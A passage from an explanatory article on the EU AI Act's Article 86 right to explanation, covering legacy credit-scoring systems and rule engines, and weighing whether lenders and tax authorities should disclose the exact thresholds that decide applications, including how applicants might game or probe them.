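Under the amended Act, organisations responsible for high-risk systems already in use before the new date generally have to comply only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this rule could keep an unchanged credit-scoring system outside Article 86 even after 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, the final deadline is 2 August 2030.

It is also unclear how far Article 86 covers documented rules. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written entirely by people, but the 2026 regulation lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among AI technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. A simple rule engine may therefore fall outside the Act, while an expert system that draws its own inferences may fall within it. Someone refused through a simple rule engine could still use the GDPR if the decision was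 fully automated.

### Disclosing exact thresholds

The exact intervals the expert requested would have let CK check her score, but companies have reasons besides trade secrecy to withhold them. If people know exactly where a limit is, some will adjust their data to get past it.

Suppose a lender favours applicants who have lived at their address for at least three years, because only 5 in 100 of them fail to repay. Once the threshold is public, 20 other applicants falsely claim to meet it, and 4 of them fail to repay. The failure rate in the group rises from 5% to 7.5% (9 out of 120). The lender may respond by raising the threshold, which would hurt honest applicants.

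However, changing one's data to meet a condition isn't always cheating. If Alex pays off enough debt to reduce the monthly payments by $250, the loan really does become easier to afford. The case for disclosure therefore depends on the type of condition:

| Condition | Likely effect of disclosing the threshold |
|---|---|
| Age of at least 18, according to an official record | People can find errors, and few can cheat |
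| Debt payments below 35% of income | Some reduce their debts, and others may hide them |
| At least three years at an address, according to the applicant | False claims are easy unless the lender checks them |
| Tax deductions above €5,000 trigger an inspection | People may claim €4,990 to avoid it |

Secrecy is hard to justify for rules on benefits and taxes, because people have to know the rules to comply with them. A taxpayer who pays just before the deadline to avoid interest is doing what the law intends. Knowing the threshold for an inspection, however, mainly helps people avoid scrutiny. An authority could keep that threshold secret and still explain the legal conditions for any extra tax it charges.

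Keeping a threshold secret may also fail to stop people from finding it. If a lender's online form gives an immediate yes or no, someone could submit different debt ratios between 0% and 100%, halving the possible range each time, and locate the limit to within one percentage point in seven attempts. To prevent this, the lender would also have to restrict repeated applications. Without that restriction, an honest person who applied only once would know less about the limit than someone who tested the system.

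In most credit decisions, it seems better to disclose the threshold that decided the case and to verify the data that people could easily falsify. Where disclosure would defeat the rule's purpose, the CJEU's judgment on trade secrets offers a possible model, in which the authority or court sees the exact threshold and decides how much the affected person needs to know.
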